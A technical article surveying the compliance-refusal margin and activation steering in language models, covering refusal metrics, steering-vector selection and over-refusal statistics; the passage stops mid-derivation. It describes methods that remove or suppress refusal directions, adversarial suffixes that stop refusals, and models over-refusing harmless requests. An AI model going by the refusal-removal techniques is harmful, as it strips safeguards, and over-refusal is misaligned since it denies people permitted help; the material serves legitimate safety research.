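# Steering refusal in language models with the compliance-refusal margin

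## Background: refusal, activations and steering

The compliance-refusal margin measures how much more likely a language model is to refuse a given request than to answer it. A positive margin means refusal is more likely, and a negative one means an answer is. Researchers calculate the margin from the probabilities the model gives to its possible next words, or estimate it from the model's activations, the internal numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. They first used the margin to measure refusal, and now also use it to change how often a model refuses. They often combine it with activation steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs without changing its weights, the numbers produced by training.

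### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs of the model.

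A chat model receives the conversation in a fixed format called the chat template. The template puts marker tokens around the user's message and ends with markers that open the assistant's turn. These final markers are the same whatever the user typed, so researchers can compare activations at the same position across thousands of different requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measure some activations at the token just before the reply and treat it as the model's "decision state".

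The model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer consists mainly of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to the vector. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. If a researcher adds another vector to this sum, later layers process it along with the rest.

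After the last layer the model turns the residual stream into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them to probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing p_i by p_j cancels the sum and leaves p_i / p_j = exp(z_i − z_j). The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between logits, and the logarithm of p_i / p_j is z_i − z_j.

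*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, refused the harmless question "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?" For the first token of the reply, the model gave "I" a probability of 60.80%, "As" 20.69%, "It" 16.11%, "Kill" 0.87% and "Sure" 0.41%. "I" was thus about 148 times as probable as "Sure", a gap of 5.0 between their logits. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it never starts the reply with "Sure". Random sampling according to these probabilities would do so in roughly one reply in 240.

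Researchers pay close attention to the first response token because every later token depends on it. A reply that starts with "Sure" rarely turns into a refusal, and refusals tend to use stock phrases. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at only 0.26, because helpful answers begin in many ways. The probability of "I" is an imperfect proxy for refusal, since many helpful answers also begin with "I".

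The first token is the result of all the layers, and refusal words may rank first only in quite late layers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens. In 17 refusals of harmful requests, the word "sorry" never ranked first before layer 22, and it ranked first in all 17 by layer 23. This shows when the wording of the refusal emerges but, as the paper cautions, does not locate the computation that caused it. Steering experiments often intervene at earlier layers.

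### Refusal training and its two errors

Models learn from huge amounts of text, some of it harmful, and without further training they will often help with harmful requests. Developers therefore add refusal training, which uses examples or rewards to teach the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) describes the classic form of this training, in which the model should either comply fully or refuse, depending on the prompt.

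A model that decides whether to refuse or comply can make two kinds of error. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, as Qwen3-8B did with the Call of Duty question. Harmful compliance is giving substantive help with a request that the model should refuse. A model can avoid one of these errors entirely by always refusing or always complying, so a test that counts only one of them is close to worthless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public safety index that takes a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones. It notes that a model that refused everything would come top if compliance with harmless requests didn't count. Refusal gets the greater weight because the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns.

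The rate of over-refusal depends heavily on the model and the test. On the safe prompts of *XSTest* (2023), an early test suite for over-refusal, Llama 2 fully refused 38% and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-3 8B refused 5.2% of XSTest's safe prompts but 67.2% of the harmless queries in a harder set, OR-Bench. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of its harmless test requests when it ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation). With the system prompt of Anthropic's own app, the model refused 0.34% of them, but the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response rose from 94.67% to 99.53%. Most published steering experiments use small open models, which have much more over-refusal to remove.

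The wording of the training data seems to be part of the cause. The replies that teach refusal usually contain a boilerplate statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") followed by a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models with and without the boilerplate and found that it made them more sensitive to superficial cues, such as an alarming verb, and less reliant on what the request meant. In the paper's example pair, a Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasons alone still declined the harmful request and answered a similar harmless one. The Call of Duty refusal fits this account well, since "kill" is the only alarming word in the question.

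Some requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. A question about biology or cybersecurity may have an honest and a malicious use, and the prompt may not reveal which one applies. For this reason, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe content in the output and otherwise favours helpfulness, so the model can give general guidance and withhold the dangerous detail. Such a reply is partly a refusal and partly an answer, so a margin with only two ends probably describes it less well than the replies of a model with classic refusal training.

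### Activation steering

Retraining is one way to correct either error. Activation steering is another, and the basic operation fits on one line. In the notation of *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026):

x ← x + αv

The activation x is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. While the model runs, software replaces x with x + αv, and the remaining layers use the new value. The weights don't change, so the model returns to its original behavior as soon as the addition stops.

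To compute v, researchers usually average the activations within each of two groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other. If the groups are refused and answered requests, the result is a refusal direction. If v points towards refusal, a positive α makes refusals more likely and a negative α less likely.

The size of α alone is a poor guide to how strongly a vector steers a model. Joad and colleagues scaled their refusal directions to length one and then needed α = 100 on Gemma-2-9B but only α = 2.5 on Llama-3-8B, presumably because typical activations differ in size between the two. The same vector also has uneven effects within one model. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, a fixed vector's effect on the next-token probabilities depends on the activation it is added to and on how the later layers process the sum. The effect of a steering vector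 therefore has to be measured. Measuring it with the margin takes little compute, because the model only has to run up to the first response token and there is no need to generate and grade a whole reply.

Steering requires reading a model's activations at a particular layer and overwriting them during a run. The model's developer can do this, as can anyone who has downloaded the weights, but a customer who uses the model through a commercial interface normally cannot. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) notes that preparing to steer with the standard method requires labelled prompts and an exhaustive search through the layers for the best place to intervene.

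Computing the margin from a model's output requires less access to the model than reading it from activations. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) computes its margin from logits alone. The 20 most probable tokens were not enough, so the method needs the full set of logits, or at least the values for a chosen list of words.

### Diagnosis and control

One can read the margin to predict what the model will do (diagnosis) or act on it to change what the model does (control). The arithmetic may be the same in both cases.

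The margin, or a score close to it, can give a useful but uncertain indication of whether a model will refuse, well before the reply is complete. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored requests to Llama-3.2-3B by the log-probability of the opening "I can't", which began about 88% of the model's refusals in a set of 11,000 prompts. The score reached an AUROC of 0.764. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would give 0.5. Park and colleagues averaged their margin over the first five tokens of 720 replies to adversarially worded harmful requests. It separated harmful compliance from refusal with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for a simple keyword check on the same replies.

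*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) traces how much the attention and MLP modules in each layer push the residual stream towards refusal. It does this by contrasting eight refusal words, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", with eight compliance words, such as "Sure" and "Here".

A simple rule can turn a diagnostic into a control. Park and colleagues added one to their diagnostic that stops generation and substitutes a standard refusal if refusal has not overtaken compliance within the first five tokens. The rule reduced harmful compliance from 39.6% to 13.1%. It never stopped plain harmless questions, but it wrongly stopped 46% of harmless requests written in the same adversarial formats as the harmful ones.

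Showing that a number can be used to control refusal takes more evidence than showing that it predicts refusal, because changing the number may not change the replies. In the Call of Duty example, an intervention could close the gap between "I" and "Sure" by making "I" no more likely than "Sure". But "As" and "It" would still be far more likely than both, and either can begin a refusal as easily as "I" can, so the model might still refuse to answer the player. An experiment on control therefore has to check the replies themselves and whether the intervention has damaged anything else.

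Apart from stopping rules, the margin has four uses in controlling models, one of which is choosing a steering vector. Researchers compute many candidate vectors from different layers and token positions, then use the margin to find which one moves the model most between refusing and answering. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) included a test of this kind in its selection procedure.

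Steering also requires choosing the vector's strength, α. One can raise or lower α until the margin reaches a target, or tune it on behaviour directly. Joad and colleagues, for example, took the smallest α that produced refusals on at least 90% of harmful prompts while over-refusal stayed below a chosen limit.

Steering every request with the same strength makes no distinction between the Call of Duty player and a would-be poisoner, so other methods adapt the strength to each request. They use a gate, a test on the request or its activations that determines whether to steer and how strongly. An estimate of the margin can serve as this test.

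The last place to intervene is the output, where one changes the token probabilities and leaves the activations alone. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained models to begin each reply with a special token that marks it as a refusal or a normal response. An operator can then set a threshold on the refusal token's probability, or add a constant to its logit, to make the model refuse more or less without retraining it. Qi and colleagues avoid this training by running the model with and without an instruction to refuse everything and taking the difference between the two sets of logits as a profile of refusal. They subtract the profile to reduce refusal and add it to increase refusal. When they subtracted it for the Call of Duty question, the probability of "I" fell from 60.80% to zero, and that of "Kill" rose from under 1% to 90.27%.

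## How the margin is measured

Researchers calculate the compliance-refusal margin in four main ways, which differ in how much of the reply they use and how much compute they need.

| Method | What it compares | Computation per request | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal metric | Refusal openings with all other openings | One run over the prompt | A set of refusal tokens |
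| Two-set margin | Refusal words with compliance words | One run over the prompt | Two sets of tokens |
| Whole-response margin | The probability of a refusal with that of a helpful answer | One run over each of the two replies | Both replies, for every request |
| Sampled score | Replies graded as refusals with replies graded as answers | Several complete replies, plus a grading of each | A second model to act as judge |

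### The refusal metric

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* introduced the refusal metric as a cheap substitute for generating and checking whole replies. The metric starts from a set R of tokens that usually open the model's refusals. The researcher adds up their probabilities as the first response token, then takes the log-odds of the sum (all logarithms here are natural ones):

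P_refusal = Σ_{t in R} p_t

refusal metric = log [ P_refusal / (1 − P_refusal) ]

The metric is zero when the refusal openings have half of the probability. Log-odds spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9.

On Gemma 2B, the metric separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The paper also used it to clean its data, dropping harmful requests with a negative value and harmless requests with a positive one.

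### Refusal words against compliance words

The refusal metric counts every token outside R as a sign of compliance. The two-set margin has a second list, C, of tokens that typically open a helpful answer. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, calculate it from the logits:

M = log Σ_{t in R} exp(z_t) − log Σ_{t in C} exp(z_t)

This is a ratio of probabilities in disguise. Write Z for the sum of exp(z_j) over the whole vocabulary, which is the denominator of the softmax function. Then exp(z_t) = Z · p_t, and each half of the formula splits in two:

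log Σ_{t in R} exp(z_t) = log Z + log P(R)

log Σ_{t in C} exp(z_t) = log Z + log P(C)

Here P(R) and P(C) are the total probabilities of the two sets. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels log Z and leaves M = log [ P(R) / P(C) ]. A margin of 3 means the refusal tokens are together about 20 times as probable as the compliance tokens. The refusal metric is the special case in which C contains every token outside R.

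Because Z cancels, the researcher needs only the logits of the listed tokens. However, M carries no information about the rest of the vocabulary. If a model gives "The" a probability of 98% and "The" is on neither list, M depends entirely on how the remaining 2% is divided.

The sizes of the lists matter too, since every extra token adds some probability to its side. With 16 refusal tokens, 8 compliance tokens and equal logits for all of them, M would be log 2, or about 0.7, even though every token is equally likely. Miao and colleagues avoid this by using lists of equal size with no token in common.

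*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* measures how much each module pushes towards refusal by applying the same formula to logit-lens readings of the residual stream. A module's contribution to the margin is the change in M when the module adds its output.

### A worked example

The Call of Duty probabilities from Qi and colleagues ("I" 60.80%, "As" 20.69%, "It" 16.11%, "Kill" 0.87%, "Sure" 0.41%) are enough to calculate several margins.

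Suppose R contains "I" and "As". Their probabilities add up to 0.8149, which leaves 0.1851 for all other tokens, so the refusal metric is log(0.8149 / 0.1851), or about 1.5. Adding "It" to R raises the sum to 0.9760 and the metric to log(0.9760 / 0.0240), or about 3.7. If R contains only "I" and "As" and is compared with "Sure" alone, the two-set margin is log(0.8149 / 0.0041), or about 5.3.

| Refusal tokens | Compared with | Margin | Odds of refusal |
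|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | All other tokens | 0.4 | 1.6 to 1 |
| "I", "As" | All other tokens | 1.5 | 4.4 to 1 |
| "I", "As", "It" | All other tokens | 3.7 | 41 to 1 |
| "I", "As" | "Sure", "Kill" | 4.2 | 64 to 1 |
| "I", "As" | "Sure" | 5.3 | 199 to 1 |

The model, the question and the probabilities are the same in every row, so the margins differ only because the token sets do. A margin therefore can't be interpreted without its token sets, and margins from papers that use different sets can't be compared.

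"It" is the hardest token to classify, because it can begin a refusal ("It is against my guidelines") or an answer ("It depends on which weapon you have"). Whether R includes it also affects how large a change appears. Suppose an intervention moved 20 percentage points of probability from "I" to "It". The refusal metric would fall from 1.5 to 0.5 if R contained only "I" and "As", but would stay at 3.7 if R also contained "It".

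### How researchers choose the tokens

Different models open their refusals differently, so researchers usually choose tokens for each model family. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* compared the average probabilities of first tokens. Gemma 2B's most probable first token was "I", the start of "I cannot", across 128 harmful instructions and "Sure" across 128 harmless ones, although "I" was still among the ten most probable for the harmless instructions.

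The paper uses one refusal token for each of the Gemma, Yi, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. It uses two for Qwen's chat models, "I" (as in "I'm sorry") and "As" (as in "As an AI"). Each tokenizer has its own numbering, so even a shared word has to be looked up separately for each family. For example, the "I" that opens "I cannot" is token 306 in Llama-2, 40 in Llama-3 and 235285 in Gemma.

A set that suits one generation of models may not suit the next. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* kept "I" but dropped "As" in its comparable set for Qwen3-8B. Dropping "As" would by itself reduce the refusal metric on the Call of Duty question from 1.5 to 0.4.

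For its main results, the same paper uses one pair of sets for all its models, which keeps the calculation uniform:

- Refusal: "I", "Sorry", "sorry", "cannot", "can't", "unable", "apologize", "won't"
- Compliance: "Sure", "sure", "Here", "here", "First", "To", "Step", "Let's"

Only two of Qwen3-8B's five most probable first tokens for the Call of Duty question, "I" and "Sure", are on these lists. The top five have all but 1.12% of the probability, so the other listed tokens can have at most 1.12% in total, and the margin must be between 3.7 and 5.0. The lists leave out "As" and "It", which together have 37% of the probability.

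The paper also tested sets that it derived from the models' own replies. For three models, it had 292 replies per model to prompts that it used nowhere else in the test, and it sorted these into refusals and answers. It then took the first eight tokens of each reply and scored every token v by how much more often it appeared in refusals:

s(v) = log [ (n_R + 0.5) / (N_R − n_R + 0.5) ] − log [ (n_C + 0.5) / (N_C − n_C + 0.5) ]

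N_R is the number of refusals and n_R is the number of those that contain v. N_C and n_C are the same counts for the answers. Adding 0.5 keeps the score finite when a token appears in all or none of the replies of one kind. The paper required a token to appear at least five times and checked, by resampling the replies 2,000 times, that it stayed associated with the same kind of reply. The three or eight highest-scoring tokens became the refusal set, and the lowest-scoring ones became the compliance set.

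Some of the resulting tokens are odd. The top three refusal tokens for Llama-3.1-8B were "'t", "I" and "can", and its compliance tokens included "of" and "sentence". The method takes tokens from the first eight positions of a reply, but the margin uses only the first position, where "'t" rarely occurs. Words like "sentence" probably reflect the calibration prompts more than any general style of answering.

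The choice of token set had a large effect on the measured values. The paper added up how much more the MLP modules of Qwen3-8B raise the margin on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The total was 16.7 with the main sets, 15.4 with "I" as the refusal token, 15.4 with the three-token sets and 7.2 with the eight-token sets. The comparison between module types was more stable, with the MLP modules contributing more than the attention modules in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and token set. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the eight-token sets, where attention contributed 7.7 and the MLP modules 7.2.

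### Checking the sets against control vocabularies

A module that makes large changes to the residual stream will move the logits of almost any set of words, so a large contribution to the margin is weak evidence that the module is involved in refusal. To deal with this, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* repeated its calculation with 16 control vocabularies, each the same size as the real vocabulary.

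Eight of the controls consist of tokens drawn at random. In the other eight, the random tokens also match the originals in the length of their output vectors. The model calculates a token's logit by multiplying its output vector with the residual stream, so the logit of a token with a longer vector tends to vary more. Matching the lengths removes this source of difference between the controls and the originals.

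For each vocabulary, the paper measures how much more a module raises the margin on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and sums this difference over the layers where it is positive. It then divides the total for the refusal vocabulary by the median total for the 16 control vocabularies. A ratio near 1 means the modules move refusal words no more than they move arbitrary words.

The paper compared 18 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The ratio rose from 1.10 to 4.20 for the MLP modules and from 0.77 to 1.63 for the attention modules, and both ratios increased in all 18 pairs. So before post-training, the MLP modules distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as strongly in random words as in refusal words.

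This check rules out the explanation that the modules make larger changes in every direction. It is less able to separate refusal from other habits of phrasing, because "I", "Sure" and "Here" often open a reply and random tokens rarely do. A set of common openings unrelated to refusal would be a harder test.

### Comparing whole replies

Complete replies can take the place of token sets. For each harmless request x that a model might wrongly refuse, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, take a refusal y′ and a helpful answer y. They define the "refusal preference margin" as:

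m = log p(y′ | x) − log p(y | x)

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. A single run of the model over the finished reply gives all of these probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. If the refusal opens with "I" and the answer with "Sure", the first terms differ by 5.0, as in the Call of Duty example, and the later tokens add to or subtract from that gap.

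The sum of a reply's token log-probabilities depends heavily on its length. Suppose that every token in both replies has a probability of 0.8. A refusal of 10 tokens then has a log-probability of −2.2, and an answer of 200 tokens has one of −44.6. The margin favours refusal by 42, even though the probability per token is the same. The margin also covers only two specific wordings, and the model could refuse or answer in many others.

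Length matters less when one compares the same two replies before and after a change to the model, which is how Chen and colleagues use the margin. They ask what happens to a harmless request when training teaches the model to refuse harmful ones. Let g′ be the gradient of the training loss for the refusal, g the gradient for the helpful answer and ḡ the average gradient for the harmful examples. (A gradient gives the change in the weights that would increase the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way.) For a small learning rate η, one training step on the harmful examples changes the margin by approximately:

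Δm ≈ η (g′ − g) · ḡ

The margin rises if ḡ has a larger dot product with g′ than with g. Chen and colleagues found that, in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients for harmful requests were more similar to the gradients for refusing harmless look-alikes than to the gradients for answering them. Learning to refuse the harmful requests would therefore tend to raise the margin on the harmless ones too, which is one possible cause of over-refusal.

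### Sampling and judging replies

Some refusals contain no typical refusal words, so a list of refusal openings would miss them. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) studied Chinese open models on politically sensitive questions. The models often responded with the government's position, changed the subject or left out the relevant facts. In one example, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking praised the state's approach to the internet and never declined to answer.

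García-Ferrero and colleagues therefore sample K answers to each request and have a judge model grade them. The grade z_k of answer k runs from −1 for a non-refusal to +1 for a refusal. They also calculate s_k, the average log-probability per token of the answer, which removes most of the effect of length. These averages determine how much weight each answer gets:

w_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

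c(x) = Σ_k w_k z_k

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour probable answers, and the paper sets it to 1. The score c(x) is a weighted average of the grades, so it lies between −1 and 1. For models that reason before they answer, only the final answer counts. The paper uses the scores mainly to build steering vectors.

Suppose three answers have typical probabilities per token of 0.82, 0.67 and 0.41, and the judge grades the first two as refusals and the third as a non-refusal. The weights are 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22, and the score is 0.57. A plain average of the grades would be 0.33. The weighting arguably counts probability twice, since sampling already produces probable answers more often.

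The score comes closer to actual behaviour than the other three definitions, but it distinguishes poorly between strong preferences. If all K answers are refusals, c(x) is 1 whether the model would comply one time in a hundred or one time in a million, even though the log-odds of refusal are 4.6 in the first case and 13.8 in the second.

### Reading the margin from activations

All four definitions use the model's output. A researcher with access to the activations can estimate the margin before the model produces its output, by projecting the residual stream onto a refusal direction. If h is the residual stream activation and w is the refusal direction scaled to length one, the projection is the dot product w · h, which measures how far h extends along w.

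The model's last step shows why such a number might track the margin. A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector u and the final residual stream after normalisation, h_final. The gap between two logits is therefore:

z_I − z_Sure = (u_I − u_Sure) · h_final

Apart from scale, the margin is the projection of the final-layer activation onto the direction u_I − u_Sure. This exact formula doesn't hold at earlier layers, because the remaining layers still transform the activation, so researchers have to estimate the direction from examples.

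*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* measured the cosine similarity between the activation and its refusal direction, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. In Qwen 1.8B, this similarity was high for 128 harmful requests and much lower for 128 harmless ones. It stayed high when random text was added to the end of the harmful requests, but an adversarial suffix that stopped the model from refusing reduced it to roughly the level of the harmless requests.

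Miao and colleagues obtain their direction from a probe, a simple classifier that they train at each layer to distinguish refused from answered requests. The probe's weights, converted to the scale of the activations, give w. They then divide the projection by its standard deviation σ over a set of ordinary requests:

q(h) = (w · h) / σ

A difference of 1 in q is one standard deviation. The probe predicts refusal when q exceeds a threshold, which need not be zero. Miao and colleagues read the activation at the last position before the reply and treat q as a proxy for the model's first-token decision. The best probes at this position reached an AUROC of 0.998 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.990 on Qwen3-8B. Probes at the end of the user's message did almost as well, at 0.99 and 0.98.

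Harm and refusal nearly coincide in this kind of data. In the half of the requests that Miao and colleagues kept for validation, both models refused all 128 harmful requests in their emotionally neutral form. Llama refused only 22 of the 128 harmless ones, and Qwen only 8. A perfect detector of harm with no other information about refusal would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.93 for Llama and 0.97 for Qwen. High scores like these on mixed requests are only modest evidence that a projection measures refusal rather than harm. Separating refused harmless requests from answered harmless ones would be a stricter test.

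García-Ferrero and colleagues check the projection against graded replies. At each layer, they calculate the correlation between the projections of held-out requests and the scores c(x), and they penalise layers where the projection and the score differ on whether the model refuses.

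## Using the margin to build and choose a steering vector

Averaging activations at different layers and token positions produces many candidate refusal directions, and researchers can use the margin to test each one with little compute.

### Averages over harmful and harmless requests

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* set the pattern that much later work follows. The paper ran each model on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". It recorded the residual stream at every layer, for each of the template tokens that come between the user's message and the reply. For each layer and position, it averaged the activations within the two groups and subtracted:

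r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

This is the difference-in-means method. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such template tokens, so the method gives 160 candidates.

The length of r also gives a natural steering strength, because it is the distance between the two averages. Adding r once (α = 1) moves a typical harmless request to roughly where a typical harmful one lies.

In these two groups, the harmful prompts are nearly the same ones the model refuses, and the groups come from datasets with different writing styles. Subtracting the averages can't separate harm, refusal and style, so r probably contains some of each.

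### Three conditions for a usable vector

The paper tested the candidates on 32 further harmful and 32 further harmless requests. It kept only candidates that met three conditions:

- Adding the vector makes the average refusal metric positive on harmless requests.
- Removing the direction barely changes the first-token probabilities on harmless requests, with an average KL divergence below 0.1.
- The vector comes from the first 80% of the model's layers.

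Removing the direction weakens the model's refusal of harmful requests, and the paper chose the remaining candidate with the strongest effect of this kind.

The first condition excludes vectors that can't induce refusal. It is a low bar, since a metric of zero means only that refusal openings have even odds. Some of the chosen vectors cleared it easily and one barely did:

| Model | Layer | Refusal metric on harmless requests, vector added | Odds of a refusal opening | KL divergence |
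|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 7.68 | 2,170 to 1 | 0.064 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 6.85 | 945 to 1 | 0.091 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 2.79 | 16 to 1 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 1.89 | 6.6 to 1 | 0.034 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 0.13 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.021 |

The second condition limits side effects. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p:

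KL = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmless request with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "Here" otherwise. If an intervention reduced "Sure" to 75%, the divergence would be 0.07, under the limit, while a reduction to 70% would put it over the limit at 0.12.

In the paper, this test measures divergence with the direction removed. Requiring a small divergence with the vector added would conflict with the first condition, because a vector that makes a model refuse harmless requests has to change the first token a great deal. The test therefore gives little information about the side effects of adding the vector. It also covers only the first token, so it can miss damage later in the reply.

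The third condition guards against vectors that raise the refusal metric without making the model refuse. Near the end of the network, adding a multiple of the output vector for "I" raises that token's logit. In a model whose only refusal token is "I", this would make the metric arbitrarily high. But the model might then continue with "I'd be happy to help", because only the first word has changed. This is harder to do at earlier layers, since the remaining layers transform the vector before it reaches the output.

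The 80% limit is a rule of thumb that excludes the layers where the loophole is widest. A vector from one of the remaining layers could still use it. The vector for Qwen 72B came from layer 62, just below the cut-off at layer 64.

Stronger evidence comes from complete replies. In the paper's test on 100 harmless requests, adding each chosen vector at its original layer and at every token position induced refusals in all 13 models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga and warned that the poses could strain the body. A vector that only made the models say "I" would be unlikely to produce a refusal with a made-up reason.

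### Which layers work

The choice of layer can matter a lot even well before the last fifth of the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied malicious requests in Indian languages that a multilingual model had answered. Adding a harmfulness direction at layer 8 restored refusal in 93% of cases, compared with 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14 with the same steering strength. The paper concludes that whether the model refuses or complies is settled at around layers 11 and 12, and that steering after that comes too late.

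The same experiment tested a refusal direction taken from the output position. It separated refusals from answers cleanly but restored refusal in at most one of five attempts. A vector can therefore indicate refusal well without reliably causing it, which is a reason to test candidates by steering with them, as the first condition does.

The selection procedure was still in use in 2026. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, kept the three conditions but changed how they rank the candidates that pass. They convert each average metric m back into a probability with the sigmoid function:

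σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

They then choose the vector that moves this probability furthest towards refusal on harmless requests and away from refusal on harmful ones. Converting the metric to a probability stops extreme values from dominating. For example, raising the metric from 2 to 7 raises the probability only from 0.88 to 0.999. The chosen vectors raised the refusal rate on 200 harmless requests from at most 1% to at least 97% on each of three small models.

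### Training a vector on the margin

Researchers can also optimise a vector directly. Cheng and colleagues trained some of theirs on pairs of replies to the same request, one desired and one undesired, using this quantity:

Δ = (β / |y_d|) log p(y_d | x) − (1 / |y_u|) log p(y_u | x)

Here y_d is the desired reply, y_u is the undesired one, and |y| is the number of tokens in a reply. The model computes both probabilities with the vector added, and training adjusts the vector to raise Δ. The factor β is at least 1 and gives extra weight to a desired reply to which the unsteered model assigns low probability. If the desired reply is a refusal, Δ is a whole-response margin normalized for reply length.

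The trained vectors induced refusal about as well as the difference-in-means vectors. They pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but they acted through largely the same connections inside the model. All of them used the layer the selection procedure had picked. It seems that many different vectors can induce refusal at a good layer, and that training a vector doesn't remove the need to find that layer.

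Refusal tokens can also help to repair a vector built for something else. A vector that steers a model's self-awareness or its interest in power can weaken its refusals as a side effect. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn which component of such a vector does the damage and remove it. On harmful requests they minimise:

D_R = Σ_{t in R} p_t log(p_t / q_t)

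where p comes from the original model, q comes from the steered one, and R is a small set of refusal tokens. D_R falls as the steered model gives these tokens more probability. Always refusing would be an easy way to minimise it, so the method also requires that refusal tokens become no more likely on harmless requests and that the intended steering effect survives.

Steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of harmful compliance across several kinds of adversarial prompt from 1.5% to 12.5%, and the correction lowered it to 2.3%. Subtracting the standard refusal direction from the vector lowered it only to 10.8%.

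### Choosing a vector from activations alone

All these methods need a list of refusal tokens or a set of example replies. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) points out that a refusal may begin like an answer, as in "Here's why I cannot help". It scores candidate difference-in-means vectors by comparing activations and ignores which words the model would produce.

The idea is that a good vector should make harmless requests look like harmful ones inside the model, and the reverse. Let a be the average activations on harmless requests and b those on harmful requests. Let a₊ be the harmless average after adding the vector, and b₋ the harmful average after removing the direction. The method picks the candidate with the highest value of:

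S = cos(a₊, b) + cos(b₋, a)

It measures these similarities at the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless requests look least alike.

The method still depends partly on the model's output, because it keeps the KL limit, which uses output probabilities. It also keeps the ban on the last 20% of layers and adds a filter for a problem specific to this method. Vectors from the last position before the reply can sharply raise the similarity in late layers without affecting refusal, because that position is next to the first response token. Siu and colleagues therefore discard last-position candidates from layers beyond the point where the other positions typically peak.

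On ordinary models, the method was generally competitive with selection by refusal tokens, though sometimes worse. It did better when a system prompt told the model to answer everything with "I can't fulfill that request". Every response then opens with the same refusal, so the refusal metric can't distinguish between requests. When this prompt was added only to the requests used to choose among candidate vectors, the method chose the same layer and position as without it in 10 of 12 cases.

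The selection method worked less well when the requests used to build the candidate vectors also included the prompt. On Qwen2.5-72B, the chosen vector made the model refuse only 1% of harmless requests, down from 63%. The method could only choose among the candidates it was given, and the averages used to build them had become much less useful.

Siu and colleagues also tried to restore refusal in five models that had lost much of it. Adding the chosen vector at α = 1 cut harmful compliance by 10–20%, with a minor effect on over-refusal. Larger values of α gave inconsistent results and increased harmful compliance in one model.

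### Weighting requests by how strongly the model refuses them

Difference-in-means gives every request in a group equal weight, whether the model always refuses it or only barely does. A weighted mean gives the clearer cases more weight. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) introduced this weighting for gender bias, and *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) adapted it to refusal.

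They sample several openings s of a reply to each request x, and match each one against lists of typical phrases. The label f(s) is 1 for a refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 if the opening is unclear. The request's score is:

score(x) = Σ_s p(s | x) f(s)

This sorts the requests into a refused group, an answered group and a neutral group near zero. The average activation of the neutral group, h₀, serves as a reference point. For the refused group, the weighted mean is:

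m_refuse = Σ_x score(x) (h(x) − h₀) / Σ_x score(x)

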